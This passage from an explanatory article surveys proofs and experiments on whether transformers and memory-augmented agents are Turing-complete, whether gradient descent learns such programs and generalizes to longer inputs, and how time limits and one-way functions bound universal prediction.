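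Turing-completeness requires a single system to handle inputs of every length. Cui and colleagues argue that most published proofs about transformers show only that for each length some transformer works, which is a claim about a scaling family. The table sorts four of the proofs they surveyed, including a 2019 proof by Jorge Pérez and colleagues and a 2023 proof about looped transformers by Angeliki Giannou and colleagues.

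| Proof | What the window must hold | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Pérez and colleagues | the input and all written tokens | unlimited |
| Merrill and Sabharwal | the input and all written tokens | grows with the logarithm of their number |
| Giannou and colleagues | the input | grows with the logarithm of its length |
| Li and Wang | the memory of the simulated machine | constant |

A system with a fixed number of states can't compute every computable function, so some part of the system has to grow in any such proof. In these four proofs, the transformer itself grows. Cui and colleagues compare them to a classical result about circuits. If a Turing machine solves a problem in time t(n), then circuits of size about t(n)² also solve it, with a different circuit for each input length. That result doesn't show that any single circuit is universal, so they read the scaling results as bounds on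 resources.

Comparing Li and Wang's construction to a circuit family is a little harsh, because they change only the position encoding, following one explicit formula, while a circuit family can have an unrelated design for every length. Still, someone has to change the model before it can handle a larger computation.

### Summaries, queues and stores

When the context window fills up, coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex CLI can replace part of the history with a shorter summary. Cui and colleagues prove that a fixed system with no other way to manage its context can recognize only regular languages. The system reads its input from left to right and never returns to text that a summary has replaced. Anything it retains from that text is in the window, which has a finite number of possible contents, so a finite-state machine can simulate the system.

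Such a system can't check whether the second half of a long string repeats the first. If the first half has more bits than the window can hold, many different first halves must lead to the same window contents. The system then gives the same answer for all of them when it reads a given second half, although only one of them matches it. Brösamle and Eckstein's summaries avoid this problem only because their window grows with the memory of the simulated machine, which leaves room for the whole tape.

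The context manager can also treat the text as a queue. The model reads the first few tokens, and the context manager appends the output token to the end of the queue and deletes the first token, so the queue keeps the length n of the input. Cui and colleagues prove that these systems have exactly the power of Turing machines with memory proportional to n. A Turing machine with that much memory can store the queue and calculate each new token. Conversely, a one-layer transformer with a window of two tokens can simulate any such Turing machine in this way, because it can implement any table that assigns an output token to each pair of input tokens. With a suitable table, for example, the system can check for a repeated string by moving marks around the queue and comparing one pair of symbols at a time.

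A language model connected to an external memory that it can read and write is Turing complete. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) connected Flan-U-PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model, to a dictionary that stores values by name. The dictionary holds the tape of a simulated Turing machine, one cell per entry, and the position of the machine's head. In each cycle, a short program fetches a prompt from the dictionary, inserts the symbol from the current cell, runs the model and saves the values assigned in the model's output.

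The simulated machine, U₁₅,₂, is one of the smallest known universal Turing machines, with 15 states and two symbols. Each state has its own prompt. In state A, for example, the model must leave the symbol unchanged and move the head right, then switch to state B if the symbol was 0 or stay in A if it was 1. The surrounding program keeps track of the head's position, so the model never has to read or write a cell number, and a fixed window is enough for a tape of any length. The model receives at most 30 different prompts, and the simulation is exact if it responds correctly to each. Schuurmans restricted the surrounding program to operations that a finite-state machine can perform, so that it couldn't supply the universality by itself.

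These systems depend on exact retrieval. *Neural Paging* (Chen and Liu, 2026) restates the result for agents that store their memory in blocks, and assumes that an agent can always fetch a block by its address. Searching for text with a similar meaning does not guarantee that the agent finds the right block. If each fetch succeeds with probability 99.9%, the chance that 1,000 fetches all succeed is about 37%.

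### A sliding window as a Lag system

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, removed the dictionary and the program that interprets the model's output. The remaining queue and sliding window form a Lag system, a model of computation that Hao Wang introduced in 1963. At each step, a Lag system finds the rule in its list that matches the first few symbols of its string, appends that rule's output to the end and deletes the first symbol.

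To simulate a Turing machine, the string holds the tape in a circle, with a mark on the symbol at the machine's head. Suppose the string is A B C′ D, where the prime is the mark, and the window holds two symbols. The mark moves left as follows:

| First two symbols | Appended symbol | New string |
|---|---|---|
| A B | A | B C′ D A |
| B C′ | B′ | C′ D A B′ |
| C′ D | C | D A B′ C |

Moving the mark right is much harder. When C′ D is at the front, the system can rewrite C but not D. One step later, D is at the front, but the mark has left the window, so no rule can determine that D should receive it. Information therefore travels only to the left, and a message from C to D has to go all the way around the circle.

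The proof does this with several signals. A marker stays at C while a fast signal circles the queue, and a slow signal moves one place left each time the fast one passes it. When the slow signal reaches D, it appears in the window together with the marker at C, which triggers a final signal that moves the head's mark to D. For a queue of n symbols, the process takes n(n − 1)² + n + 1 steps, which is almost a billion for n = 1,000.

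If every rule appends one symbol, the queue can't grow, and the system has only linear memory. To get full Turing power, Schuurmans and colleagues let some rules append two symbols. When the head reaches the marker at the end of the tape, such a rule adds a blank cell and a new end marker. Their translation of U₁₅,₂ has 2,027 rules over 262 symbols, and only 16 of the rules append two symbols. Cui and colleagues outline how an ordinary model that outputs one token at a time could apply these 16 rules if a context manager ran it twice on the same pair before deleting anything.

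### What the check of the rules establishes

Schuurmans and colleagues then tested whether Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, could apply the rules. They wrote a prompt containing the complete rule set, added each possible pair of symbols in turn, and always took the most likely output. The model gave the right output for all 2,027 rules.

The system never encounters a pair outside this list, so the test is exhaustive. If every step is right, the whole simulation is right, for inputs of any length. This proves that one existing model, with its weights unchanged, can drive a universal computer, as long as it always repeats the answers it gave in the test. That condition is demanding, because even with one error per million steps, a single move to the right on a tape of 1,000 cells would contain about a thousand errors.

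The growing queue and the loop that moves the window are outside the model, although Schuurmans and colleagues describe it as unaided. The model itself only looks up a rule in its prompt, which a table with 2,027 rows could also do. The test also isn't about prediction, because the model's output goes to the end of a queue that may be thousands of symbols long, whereas in normal use it is a guess at the token right after the window.

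### A transformer alone and an agent with memory

Qiao, Yu and colleagues prove in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (September 2026) that a single transformer with fixed weights and fixed precision is not Turing-complete, even with an unlimited context window and a chain of thought of any length. Their transformer uses rotary position encoding, a common method that represents the distance between two tokens by angles. Once a computer rounds these angles, they repeat after some number of positions, C.

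The proof shows that once the sum 1 + 1 + … + 1 is long enough, adding C more copies of "+ 1" doesn't change the output. If the attention exponentials for the extra tokens round to zero, the tokens contribute nothing. If they don't, there are so many of them that their sum, the denominator in attention, exceeds the largest number the format can represent, and all the attention weights become zero. In both cases, the original and extended sums produce the same vectors at the last position in every layer, and therefore the same next token. The same argument applies to every later token, so the chains of thought are identical too, although the correct answers differ by C. With six decimal places, the argument requires more than 10¹² repetitions, so it has little bearing on inputs of ordinary length.

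Unlimited precision removes the rounding, but a single token can still have too little effect on the output when the input is long. In a transformer with L layers and ordinary softmax attention, changing any one token except the last in a long input of n tokens changes the final scores by at most a constant times (ln n)^(L−1)/n, which shrinks to zero as n grows. Qiao and colleagues conclude that such a transformer can't do arithmetic on inputs of every length if the right token's score must always exceed the others by a fixed margin. They leave the question open without this or a similar condition.

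Li and Wang proved that transformers with constant precision are Turing-complete. Qiao and colleagues show that no transformer of the kind they study, with one rounded encoding, works for all lengths. The results are compatible because Li and Wang's position encoding changes with the length of the window, and they show only that some encoding works for each memory size. Their model's attention also puts all its weight on the best match, however many other tokens there are, so no sum of exponentials can overflow.

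The negative result does not apply to an agent with memory, because the agent can split a long task into short ones. Qiao and colleagues construct an agent that stores the tape of a Turing machine as a string in memory, with the machine's state written at the position of the head. One transformer decides whether to continue. A search tool then copies the state and the symbols on either side of it, a second transformer writes their replacement, and another tool puts the replacement back into the string. Each round simulates one step of the machine. The tools only find, copy, replace and delete text, and they are the same for every machine.

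The second transformer always gets a short input, so the length of the tape doesn't affect it. But the first transformer reads the entire memory in every round, so its context window has to grow. By the standard of Cui and colleagues, the agent is therefore not quite a fixed system. A small change would fix this, because the code that signals a halt is in the short text that the search tool returns.

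Qiao and colleagues also compared agents with single models on 1,300 arithmetic expressions. With 30 operators, the agents were more accurate by 18 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model. On short expressions they were sometimes no better or worse, since every extra call is another chance to make a mistake. GLM-4.5-Air, for example, made 341 mathematical errors alone and 126 as an agent, but its incomplete or badly formatted answers rose from 11 to 90. The experiment supports working in small steps, but it doesn't test the theorem about unlimited inputs, because all the expressions would fit easily in a normal context window.

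### Time and memory budgets

One objection to all these results is that universality is trivial if the attached tool is itself a computer. Cui and colleagues note that if the context manager can run Python programs, the system is Turing-complete whatever the transformer does. They therefore allow the context manager only a fixed amount of extra memory and simple operations on the queue, much as Schuurmans restricted the program around the dictionary.

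These restrictions prevent the tool from doing all the computation, but the objection still largely holds. A table with 2,027 rows can replace the language model in the Lag system, so universality doesn't distinguish a large model from a small table. Universality comes from combining a simple controller with memory that can grow. When a model writes programs for an interpreter, the interpreter is already universal, and the model contributes its choice of programs.

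Every physical computer is finite, so no real agent has unlimited storage. The fixed system with an endless queue is therefore as much an idealization as the scaling family. But an agent's owner can add disks without changing the model or software, whereas a longer window or higher precision requires changing the model.

Finite systems also differ greatly in size. A window of a million 16-bit tokens holds only two megabytes, far less than a disk. Cui and colleagues note that the number of states in their bound for summarizing systems grows exponentially with the window, even though the class of languages stays the same. They call for theorems with explicit time and memory budgets instead of bare claims of universality.

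Such budgets distinguish between systems that are all Turing-complete. The table shows roughly the resources needed to simulate a million steps of a Turing machine with a 1,000-cell tape, ignoring constant factors.

| Method | Working text in the window | Text outside | Tokens or model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal's log of all steps | 1 million tokens | none | 1 million |
| Brösamle and Eckstein's summaries | 1,000 tokens | none | 1 million |
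| Li and Wang's first construction | 1,000 tokens | none | up to 1 billion |
| Schuurmans and colleagues' Lag system | 2 symbols | 1,000 symbols | up to 10¹⁵ |
| Schuurmans's dictionary | 1 symbol | 1,000 entries | 1 million |

At one call per second, the system with the dictionary would finish in less than 12 days, while the Lag system could take more than 300,000 years even at 100 steps per second. The size of the window matters even with a large store. Chen and Liu point out that if a task needs more blocks at once than the window can hold, the agent has to keep fetching text it has just discarded.

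If a predictor can update an external store after every token, it can track five objects through an endless list of permutations, count ever longer runs of zeros, or copy a repeating block longer than its window, even with a fixed limit on computation steps per symbol. These tasks take little work per symbol, so a system built for them can keep its total extra loss on such a source bounded. But if a program takes twice as long to compute each symbol as the one before, it soon exceeds any fixed limit, however large the store is. Unless a shortcut exists, the system can't compute the symbols in time, whereas Solomonoff's mixture has no time limit.

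## Whether training finds the programs that can be built by hand

A proof that a transformer can run any program usually specifies the weights by hand, whereas a language model gets its weights from gradient descent. Gradient descent starts from random weights, calculates how a small change to each one would affect the loss, and repeatedly adjusts them all slightly in the direction that lowers it. Stochastic gradient descent does this with a fresh sample of examples at each step. Because each step depends only on the slope of the loss at the current weights, training may not reach the weights in the proof, even if those weights have a lower loss.

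Suppose each example is a random string of 100 bits, labeled with the parity of a secret subset of those bits. A small network can compute any such parity. But two different parities agree on exactly half of all strings, so a network that computes the parity of all but one of the secret bits still does no better than guessing, and its loss does not show that it is close. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, finds the subset from little more than 100 examples.

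### An interpreter compiled into weights

*Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes a transformer that interprets WebAssembly, a low-level language that C programs can be compiled into. It has seven layers, vectors of 36 numbers and 18 attention heads, each with two-dimensional keys and queries. A compiler generated the weights, so the interpreter didn't have to be learned.

A prompt for adding 3 and 5 contains instructions to put both numbers on a stack, add them and output the result. The model then writes a trace of the execution, using at most five tokens per instruction. As in Merrill and Sabharwal's simulation of a Turing machine, attention adds up past changes and looks up stored values in the earlier trace. Here the model uses the sums to track the current instruction and the height of the stack. To look up values, a write to address j has the key (2j, −j²), and the query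 for address i is (i, 1). Their inner product is 2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)², which is largest when j = i. For example, when the query is for address 5, the matching key scores 25 and the keys for addresses 4 and 6 score 24.

The keys are points in a plane, so software can find the best match in time proportional to the logarithm of the trace's length, without comparing the query to every key. The system generates more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor and has run programs for millions of steps. It solved a famously hard Sudoku in under three minutes by running a compiled solver.

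*Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) describes another transformer of this kind, with eight layers and 22 types of instruction. Each forward pass executes one instruction, and explicit formulas give all the weights. Turkcan checked the transformer's subtraction on all 65,536 pairs of eight-bit numbers. Both systems show that a small transformer can implement an interpreter, but they provide no evidence that training would produce one.

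### An interpreter learned from examples

In *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a ten-layer transformer with 59.5 million weights to interpret MicroPy, a small Turing-complete language they designed. MicroPy has procedures, conditionals, recursion and objects with changeable attributes, but no built-in arithmetic, so a program has to add numbers bit by bit.

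The prompt contains the program and its current execution state, and the model writes the next step. A step either looks something up, such as the value of a variable, or simplifies an expression, for example by replacing a conditional with the branch that applies. When a procedure finishes, the surrounding software deletes its intermediate steps and keeps the result. The prompt's length therefore depends on the program's memory use rather than its running time, as in Brösamle and Eckstein's chains with summaries.

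The training data came from random, meaningless programs that ran for at most 128 steps. One generator drew whole programs from a random grammar. Since this rarely produced unusual situations, a second generator chose a situation, such as a particular nesting of unfinished calls, and then built a program that reached it. Training used about 500 billion tokens and took about a week on eight GPUs.

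Xu and colleagues then tested the model on 252 programs they had written themselves. These copied or inverted strings of bits, added and multiplied numbers of up to ten bits, and checked or solved logical formulas with up to four variables. The longest run took 7,552 steps, about 60 times the limit in training. Across roughly 225,000 steps, the model got every token right.

The model handled much longer computations than in training, but its test inputs were no longer. No test prompt exceeded 2,197 tokens, and training covered sequences of up to 4,096, the size of the window. The model can't run a program whose current state doesn't fit in 4,096 tokens. The result comes from a single training run and doesn't establish that the model would interpret every program that fits.

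The result also depended on how well the training data covered the language. When Xu and colleagues used training data with too few long updates, the model replaced one object's name with another while copying a list of 52 changes. The output was otherwise well formed, so the error was easy to miss. When the data contained no procedures without arguments, the model failed on a program that used one, getting seven tokens wrong in 3,544 steps. Adding examples of both cases fixed both errors.

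Gradient descent can find an interpreter if the training data shows the correct result of every step and covers all kinds of step. But because the prompt contains the program, the model learns only how to run programs and doesn't learn how to weigh them against each other. *Learning Universal Predictors* describes an attempt to teach models to do this by training them on the output of random programs.

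### Known solutions that training misses

If a trained network fails, the objective may favor the wrong solution, or the optimizer may fail to find the right one. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, distinguished these explanations using an objective that sums the usual log loss and the number of bits needed to describe the weights. The task was to compute the parity of a whole bit string. They used a compiler to build weights that solve the task and have a short description, then compared them with the results of training from random weights.

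| Starting weights | Objective | Bits to describe the weights | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built by hand | log loss plus description length | 870 | 100% |
| Random | log loss plus description length | 2.8 million | 60.4% |
| Random | log loss only | not applicable | 56.4% |

All three models were fully accurate on the training data. The hand-built solution, whose description is about 3,000 times shorter, scores much better on the objective, but the optimizer didn't come close to it from random weights. The failure therefore comes from the search, at least for this task.

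Shaw and colleagues looked for the cause in a simpler network that only had to copy its input. Their measure of description length gives weights shorter descriptions if they cluster tightly around a few values. The hand-built solution has several such clusters, but they merged into a single broad cluster during training. The researchers suggest that a different optimizer or a different measure might prevent the merging, so the experiment doesn't show that such solutions are unreachable in general.

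On other tasks, the optimizer has no partial progress to build on. In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) gave transformers a shuffled list of links that formed either one cycle of 2n points or two cycles of n points, and trained them to decide whether two given points were connected. Any n − 1 of the links look the same in both cases, so a model that combines fewer than n links learns nothing about the answer. With n = 7, a model with 10 million weights still hadn't learned the task after 100,000 training steps, each with 512 new examples. For models with up to 85 million weights, the number of steps required grew roughly exponentially with n.

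Abbe and colleagues prove that, for a variant with one or three cycles, a randomly initialized transformer of polynomial size can't do noticeably better than a trivial guess after polynomially many training steps. The theorem assumes limited numerical precision and steps that use the average gradient over all possible examples. Letting the model write intermediate tokens doesn't help if training rewards only the final answer. But the task becomes easy if the training data includes the walk around the cycle one point at a time, because finding the next point requires only a few tokens of the input. So there may be a chain of thought that solves a problem but can't be learned from the answers alone.

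### From short inputs to longer ones

A perfect fit to short inputs doesn't determine what a model will do with longer ones. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (He and Wu, 2026) proves this for any learner whose decisions depend on a position or a count. For every maximum training length N, there is another learner that behaves identically on all inputs up to length N but gives different answers on some longer ones. The paper also reports that one transformer reversed strings of 40 symbols without error but did no better than chance on strings of 50.

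Solomonoff's mixture gives less weight to rules that change after length N, but ordinary training has no explicit penalty for them.

He and Wu avoid the problem with a different design. Their machine has a built-in memory, so training only has to find a small table of rules for the controller. The controller never receives an address as input, only whether the current address matches an earlier one and what was stored there. To reverse a string, it has to handle just eight situations, all of which occur in strings of two symbols. After training on strings of at most five symbols, the machine was given a larger memory and reversed a string of a million symbols without error.

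How long the training examples must be depends on the rule. In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) consider an ideal learner that knows a limit on the rule's size and fits every example up to length N perfectly. They prove that no computable formula gives an N that is always large enough, even for transformers with two layers. Their proof uses C-RASP, a simple language for counting symbols that is equivalent in power to a class of transformers.

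For any polynomial equation in whole numbers, we can construct a C-RASP program that accepts a string only if its symbol counts solve the equation, so the program accepts nothing if there is no solution. With a computable formula for N, we could determine whether the equation has a solution by testing the program on all strings up to length N. No algorithm can do this for all such equations, so no such formula exists. For transformers with fixed precision, by contrast, a length exponential in the rule's size is always enough, and some rules require exponential length.

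These are worst cases, and many rules need much shorter examples. But larger models don't necessarily help. Yang and colleagues cite experiments from 2021 in which models with 50 million to 3 billion weights learned to add 15-digit numbers but failed at 20 digits. Training on 30 digits carried over to 60. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) distinguishes the length of the examples, which determines what behaviors the data can reveal, from their number, which determines how reliably a model learns those behaviors.

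Longer training can reduce a model's performance on texts longer than those it was trained on. In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026), this performance peaked after 12,000 to 28,000 steps and then declined in a run that used weight decay, a common technique that shrinks the weights slightly at each step. Without weight decay, the peak came at 44,000 steps and the score on the RULER benchmark was 55% higher, but it later fell by almost half. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, substantially reduced the decline.

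*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proves that gradient descent itself can teach a one-layer transformer to track a state through a list of changes by writing down each intermediate state. One such task is following an object through a list of permutations of five objects. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no fixed-depth transformer can do this in one pass for lists of every length.

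How far the model can go beyond the list lengths in its training depends on the kind of change the lists contain. On a dial with six positions, exactly one rotation leads from position 2 to position 5, and the model can handle much longer lists. But 24 of the 120 permutations of five objects move an object from second place to fifth. Irrelevant entries in the list then draw the model's attention away from the right one, and it can handle lists only a constant factor longer than those in training. Huang and colleagues show that the model can reach the maximum length in their setting by repeatedly solving problems twice as long and training on its own solutions.

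The format of the written steps matters too. In the cycle task, a model that learned from walks of 6 steps failed on walks of 12. Abbe and colleagues fixed this by making each step depend only on the question and the latest state, so that the model applied the same rule every time. With this format and some changes to the input, models trained on parities of up to 30 bits worked on 50 to 55 bits, and models trained on 4-digit additions worked on up to 26 digits.

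### What stochastic gradient descent can learn in principle

Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, prove that stochastic gradient descent can learn whatever any efficient algorithm can learn from examples. If an algorithm learns an unknown yes-or-no function to a given accuracy, using polynomially many examples and polynomial time, then some neural network of polynomial size reaches almost the same accuracy when stochastic gradient descent trains it on one example at a time. The network's starting weights can be constructed in polynomial time and don't depend on the function being learned.

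The network's ability to learn comes mostly from those starting weights, which contain a computer programmed with the learning algorithm. One part of the network runs the algorithm and is designed so that training cannot alter it. Other weights serve as memory, and the network is wired so that the gradient on each example changes exactly the ones the algorithm needs to overwrite. To learn a parity, for instance, the network can store the examples as equations and solve them by Gaussian elimination.

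The network can't record an example it already predicts correctly, because the example produces no gradient. This could bias the algorithm's sample, so the construction adds random bits to the inputs to prevent that.

For any fixed exponent c, gradient descent from a single set of starting weights can learn every problem that some algorithm can learn with at most n^c examples and n^c time per example, where n is the input length. But the designer has to build a general-purpose learning algorithm into those weights, and gradient descent only writes to that algorithm's memory.

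Ordinary training starts from independent random weights, which contain no such algorithm, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Ordinary training also averages the gradient over many examples, about two million tokens per step in the MicroPy experiment. Abbe and Sandon prove that a network of polynomial size can't learn parities from the exact average gradient, whatever its starting weights, if each step includes even a tiny amount of random noise. After fewer than 2^(n/10) steps, the network's accuracy on long inputs is still at most 1/2 + 2^(−n/10). The contributions of different examples almost cancel in the average, and the noise hides what remains.

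Training on single examples avoids this cancellation, but Abbe and Sandon show that it also fails on parities when the starting weights and updates are noisy enough and the steps are small. They conjecture that random starting weights alone cause failure on functions almost uncorrelated with the output of a random network.

A universal predictor must cover such functions. If a source prints random 100-bit strings, each followed by the parity of the same secret subset, a program of about 100 bits plus a constant describes it, so the total extra loss of Solomonoff's mixture is at most about that many bits. A network that never learns the subset loses one extra bit on every string. With the special starting weights, the network could learn the subset, but it would still be limited to what some algorithm can learn in polynomial time.

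## Universal prediction within a time limit

Solomonoff's mixture puts no limit on how long a program may run, but a real predictor must make each prediction in limited time. A time-bounded universal predictor would be fast and keep its total extra loss against each fast source below a constant. Whether one exists depends on how the predictor's time limit compares with the source's, and on whether a "fast" source must be quick to predict or only quick to generate.

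### A sequence that defeats a fast predictor

Putnam's diagonal argument also applies to predictors with limited computation time. It constructs a sequence in which each bit is the one to which the predictor gives the lower probability. If the predictor takes at most n² steps to make its nth prediction, computing the first n bits of the sequence requires n predictions, which take at most roughly n³ steps in total.

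The same construction works for any other polynomial, and the resulting sequence can always be generated in polynomial time. So no polynomial-time predictor is universal for all polynomial-time sequences. A program could run a language model with a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens and always write the least likely token, and the model's loss would be at least 16 bits per token.

Sterkenburg explains that a mixture of all computable predictors succeeds on every computable pattern but is not computable. Similarly, a mixture of all polynomial-time predictors doesn't run in polynomial time.

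To see how far this pattern extends, Hutter compared seven classes of probability assignments, which differ in how well a computer can approximate them. One assignment dominates another if it gives every string at least a constant fraction of the other's probability, which keeps its total extra loss below a constant. No assignment that a computer can calculate to any desired accuracy dominates all computable ones. Solomonoff's mixture M does, and it also dominates every other assignment that a computer can approximate from below. The diagonal argument doesn't apply to M because a computer approximating it from below can never determine which of the two next bits has the lower probability. In the widest class Hutter considered, where estimates may both rise and fall before converging, no member dominates all the others.

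A predictor with a time limit cannot avoid the problem this way. It must give definite probabilities within a fixed number of steps, so another program can compute them and choose a sequence that it predicts badly.

*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) concludes that powerful computable predictors must be complex. A predictor with a program of L bits fails on its diagonal sequence, whose program is only a constant number of bits longer. To succeed on every sequence with a program of up to n bits, a predictor therefore needs a program of about n bits.

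*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that no computable approximation shares the long-run behavior of Solomonoff's method, and that an ideal so far from anything computable is useless as a guide to designing artificial agents. That conclusion is too strong if the aim is only to predict programs that run within a time limit, because a computable mixture can keep the constant bound for those programs.

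### A mixture of fast programs

We can treat each of the 2³⁰ (about a billion) strings of 30 bits as a program that reads the sequence so far and outputs a probability for the next bit. We allow each program a million steps per prediction, and if it doesn't finish, we count its prediction as 1/2. Every program starts with a weight of 2⁻³⁰. After each bit, we multiply each program's weight by the probability it gave to that bit, then rescale the weights to add up to 1.

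The general bound on mixtures implies that this predictor loses at most log₂ 2³⁰ = 30 bits more than the best program on any sequence, regardless of length. The weights can shift quickly. If one program assigns probability 0.9 to the correct symbol at every step and all the others assign 1/2, it outweighs the rest combined after 36 symbols.

Mixing all 30-bit programs means running about a billion of them per prediction, for a total of up to 10¹⁵ steps. Thirty bits is less than four characters of ordinary text, and each additional bit doubles the computation. Mixing all 100-bit programs would mean running about 10³⁰ of them for every symbol.

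The diagonal argument also applies to this mixture, but computing the sequence it fails to predict takes about 10¹⁵ steps per bit, far more than the million steps each program may use. For mixtures of much longer programs, the program that generates the corresponding sequence is well within the length limit, because it only has to describe the construction and the two limits, so only the time limit excludes it from the mixture.

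We can also let the set of programs grow. At the nth symbol, include all programs of up to log₂ n bits, of which there are fewer than 2n, and run each for up to n² steps. A prediction then takes about 2n³ steps, so the mixture runs in polynomial time. A program of L bits joins at symbol 2^L and counts as predicting 1/2 until then. The mixture's loss exceeds that program's by at most 2^L bits from the symbols before the program joins, plus slightly more than L bits for the program's small initial weight.

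This growing mixture is universal for all predictors that need at most n² steps for the nth symbol, because 2^L depends only on the program. But for a program of 30 bits, the constant is about a billion bits, compared with about 30 bits plus a constant for Solomonoff's mixture. Replacing the fixed time limit with a gradual penalty for running time, as a speed prior does, changes which programs get the most weight. It is harder to determine whether any fast predictor can reduce the constant from 2^L to nearly L.

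### Data that are easier to generate than to predict

Cryptography suggests that no fast predictor can do this. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from coin flips. Suppose a generator stretches a random 256-bit seed into a million bits.

Solomonoff's mixture loses about 256 bits on this string, plus a constant for the length of the generator's program. At the start, all 2^256 (about 10^77) seeds are possible. Each observed bit rules out about half of the remaining seeds, so after roughly 256 bits only the correct seed is left, which determines the rest of the string. But no computer could check that many seeds.

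An efficient predictor loses nearly a million bits if the generator is secure. To save at least 100 bits on a string compared with guessing, a predictor must give that string a probability of at least 2^−999,900. The probabilities of all million-bit strings add up to 1, so the predictor can do this for at most 2^999,900 strings, a fraction of 2^−100 of the total. It therefore almost never saves 100 bits on real coin flips. If it saved that much on even 1% of the generator's outputs, anyone could tell those outputs from coin flips by measuring the predictor's loss, and the generator wouldn't be secure.

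The argument applies to every efficient predictor, including a transformer with a chain of thought, repeated layers or external memory. Training on the generator's outputs for other seeds doesn't help, because the training would be part of an efficient attack. A predictor that happened to contain the right seed could predict the output, so the claim is about a seed chosen at random after the predictor is fixed. The growing mixture eventually includes a program with the right seed, but not before symbol 2^256.

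Without a time limit, if a program can sample from a source, a program can also compute the source's probabilities by trying every possible random input. With a time limit, if secure pseudorandom generators exist, some sources can be sampled quickly even though no program can compute their probabilities quickly. A mixture of fast predictors therefore competes with every fast predictor, but it doesn't cover every source that a program can sample from quickly.

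*One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (Nandakumar, Pulari and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this for infinite sequences, using gamblers instead of predictors. A gambler who bets at fair odds in proportion to a predictor's probabilities multiplies the starting capital by 2^100 whenever the predictor saves 100 bits. If one-way functions exist, some sequences have long opening segments that fast programs far shorter than those segments can print, yet no polynomial-time gambler can exploit this. The gap between information per bit as measured by short fast programs and as measured by betting can be arbitrarily close to its maximum of 1.

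The gap between the two measures is specific to time limits. Nandakumar and colleagues note that the measures agree for every sequence when there is no resource limit, or when only memory is limited, to a polynomial amount. A computer with limited memory can reuse the same space to try each seed, although the search may take exponential time.

### One-way functions and universal prediction

A one-way function is easy to compute, but no efficient algorithm can invert it on typical outputs. Multiplying two large primes is a standard candidate, since nobody knows a fast way to recover the primes from their product on an ordinary computer. Johan Håstad and colleagues proved that any one-way function can be turned into a pseudorandom generator. Conversely, a secure generator is a one-way function, because an algorithm that recovered seeds could recognize the generator's outputs.

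*No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances* (Impagliazzo and Levin, 1990) connected these functions to a time-bounded version of Solomonoff's mixture. The time-bounded universal distribution Qᵗ is the distribution of what a universal machine U has printed after t steps when its input is t coin flips. If a program of s bits generates a source and t is large enough for U to imitate it, the total log loss from predicting with Qᵗ would be only about s bits higher than from predicting with the true probabilities, for the same reason as with M.

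Sampling from Qᵗ takes just t steps, but prediction requires knowing how Qᵗ continues a given string. Consider the function that runs U on coin flips and returns the first i symbols of the output. Suppose an algorithm could take typical output symbols and find random coin flips that produce them. Running U on those flips would then give a next symbol with the correct probability, and repeating this many times would give an estimate of the next symbol's distribution. Such an algorithm exists if there are no one-way functions. If one-way functions exist, so do pseudorandom generators, and efficient universal prediction is impossible.

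Impagliazzo and Levin concluded that universal prediction is possible exactly when cryptography is impossible, but they left out most of the proof. *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2023) supplied it. One of its theorems covers processes that have a random hidden state of s bits and may update it after every symbol. If one-way functions don't exist, a single efficient algorithm learns all such processes without knowing how they work. It needs on the order of s/(ε²δ) symbols to bring its predicted distribution within ε of the true one at all but a fraction δ of positions. For s = 256 and ε = δ = 0.1, that is 256,000 symbols, up to a constant factor. Conversely, this kind of learning is possible only if one-way functions don't exist.

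Pessiland is Russell Impagliazzo's name for a hypothetical world in which many problems in NP are hard even on typical instances, yet there are no one-way functions. (NP contains the problems whose solutions are easy to check.) Such a world would have neither fast general methods for these problems nor secure cryptography, but Hirahara and Nanashima show that machine learning would be easy there. Whether Pessiland can be ruled out is a long-standing open question, according to their paper *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland*. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that P differs from NP.

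The 2023 algorithm works for typical hidden states, but it can be very slow on a few unusual ones. *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2025) removes this exception under the stronger assumption that an efficient algorithm can estimate the length of the shortest fast program for any string. The resulting predictor works for every source with a fast generator. Its running time is polynomial in the generator's, and the number of symbols it needs is proportional to the length of the generator's program. The assumption can hold only if one-way functions do not exist.

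They also construct a family of polynomial-time predictors without any unproven assumption. Each predictor cuts the sequence into short blocks and gives U the earlier blocks as extra input. It then runs U on random programs until one prints the part of the current block that has already appeared, and predicts that program's next bit. Because the block is short, finding a match doesn't take too many attempts.

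This family is optimal in a limited sense. If efficient algorithms can predict a source to any fixed accuracy at nearly all positions, then members of the family can too. The diagonal argument works against each member but not against the whole family, because the members have different polynomial time limits. Unlike a bound on total loss, the guarantee allows a small error per symbol forever. Hirahara and Nanashima say the predictors may be too slow to use, because running random programs on a universal machine introduces a very large constant. They contrast these predictors with large language models, which work well in practice but may not be optimal in this sense.

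### Predicting labels under every fast process

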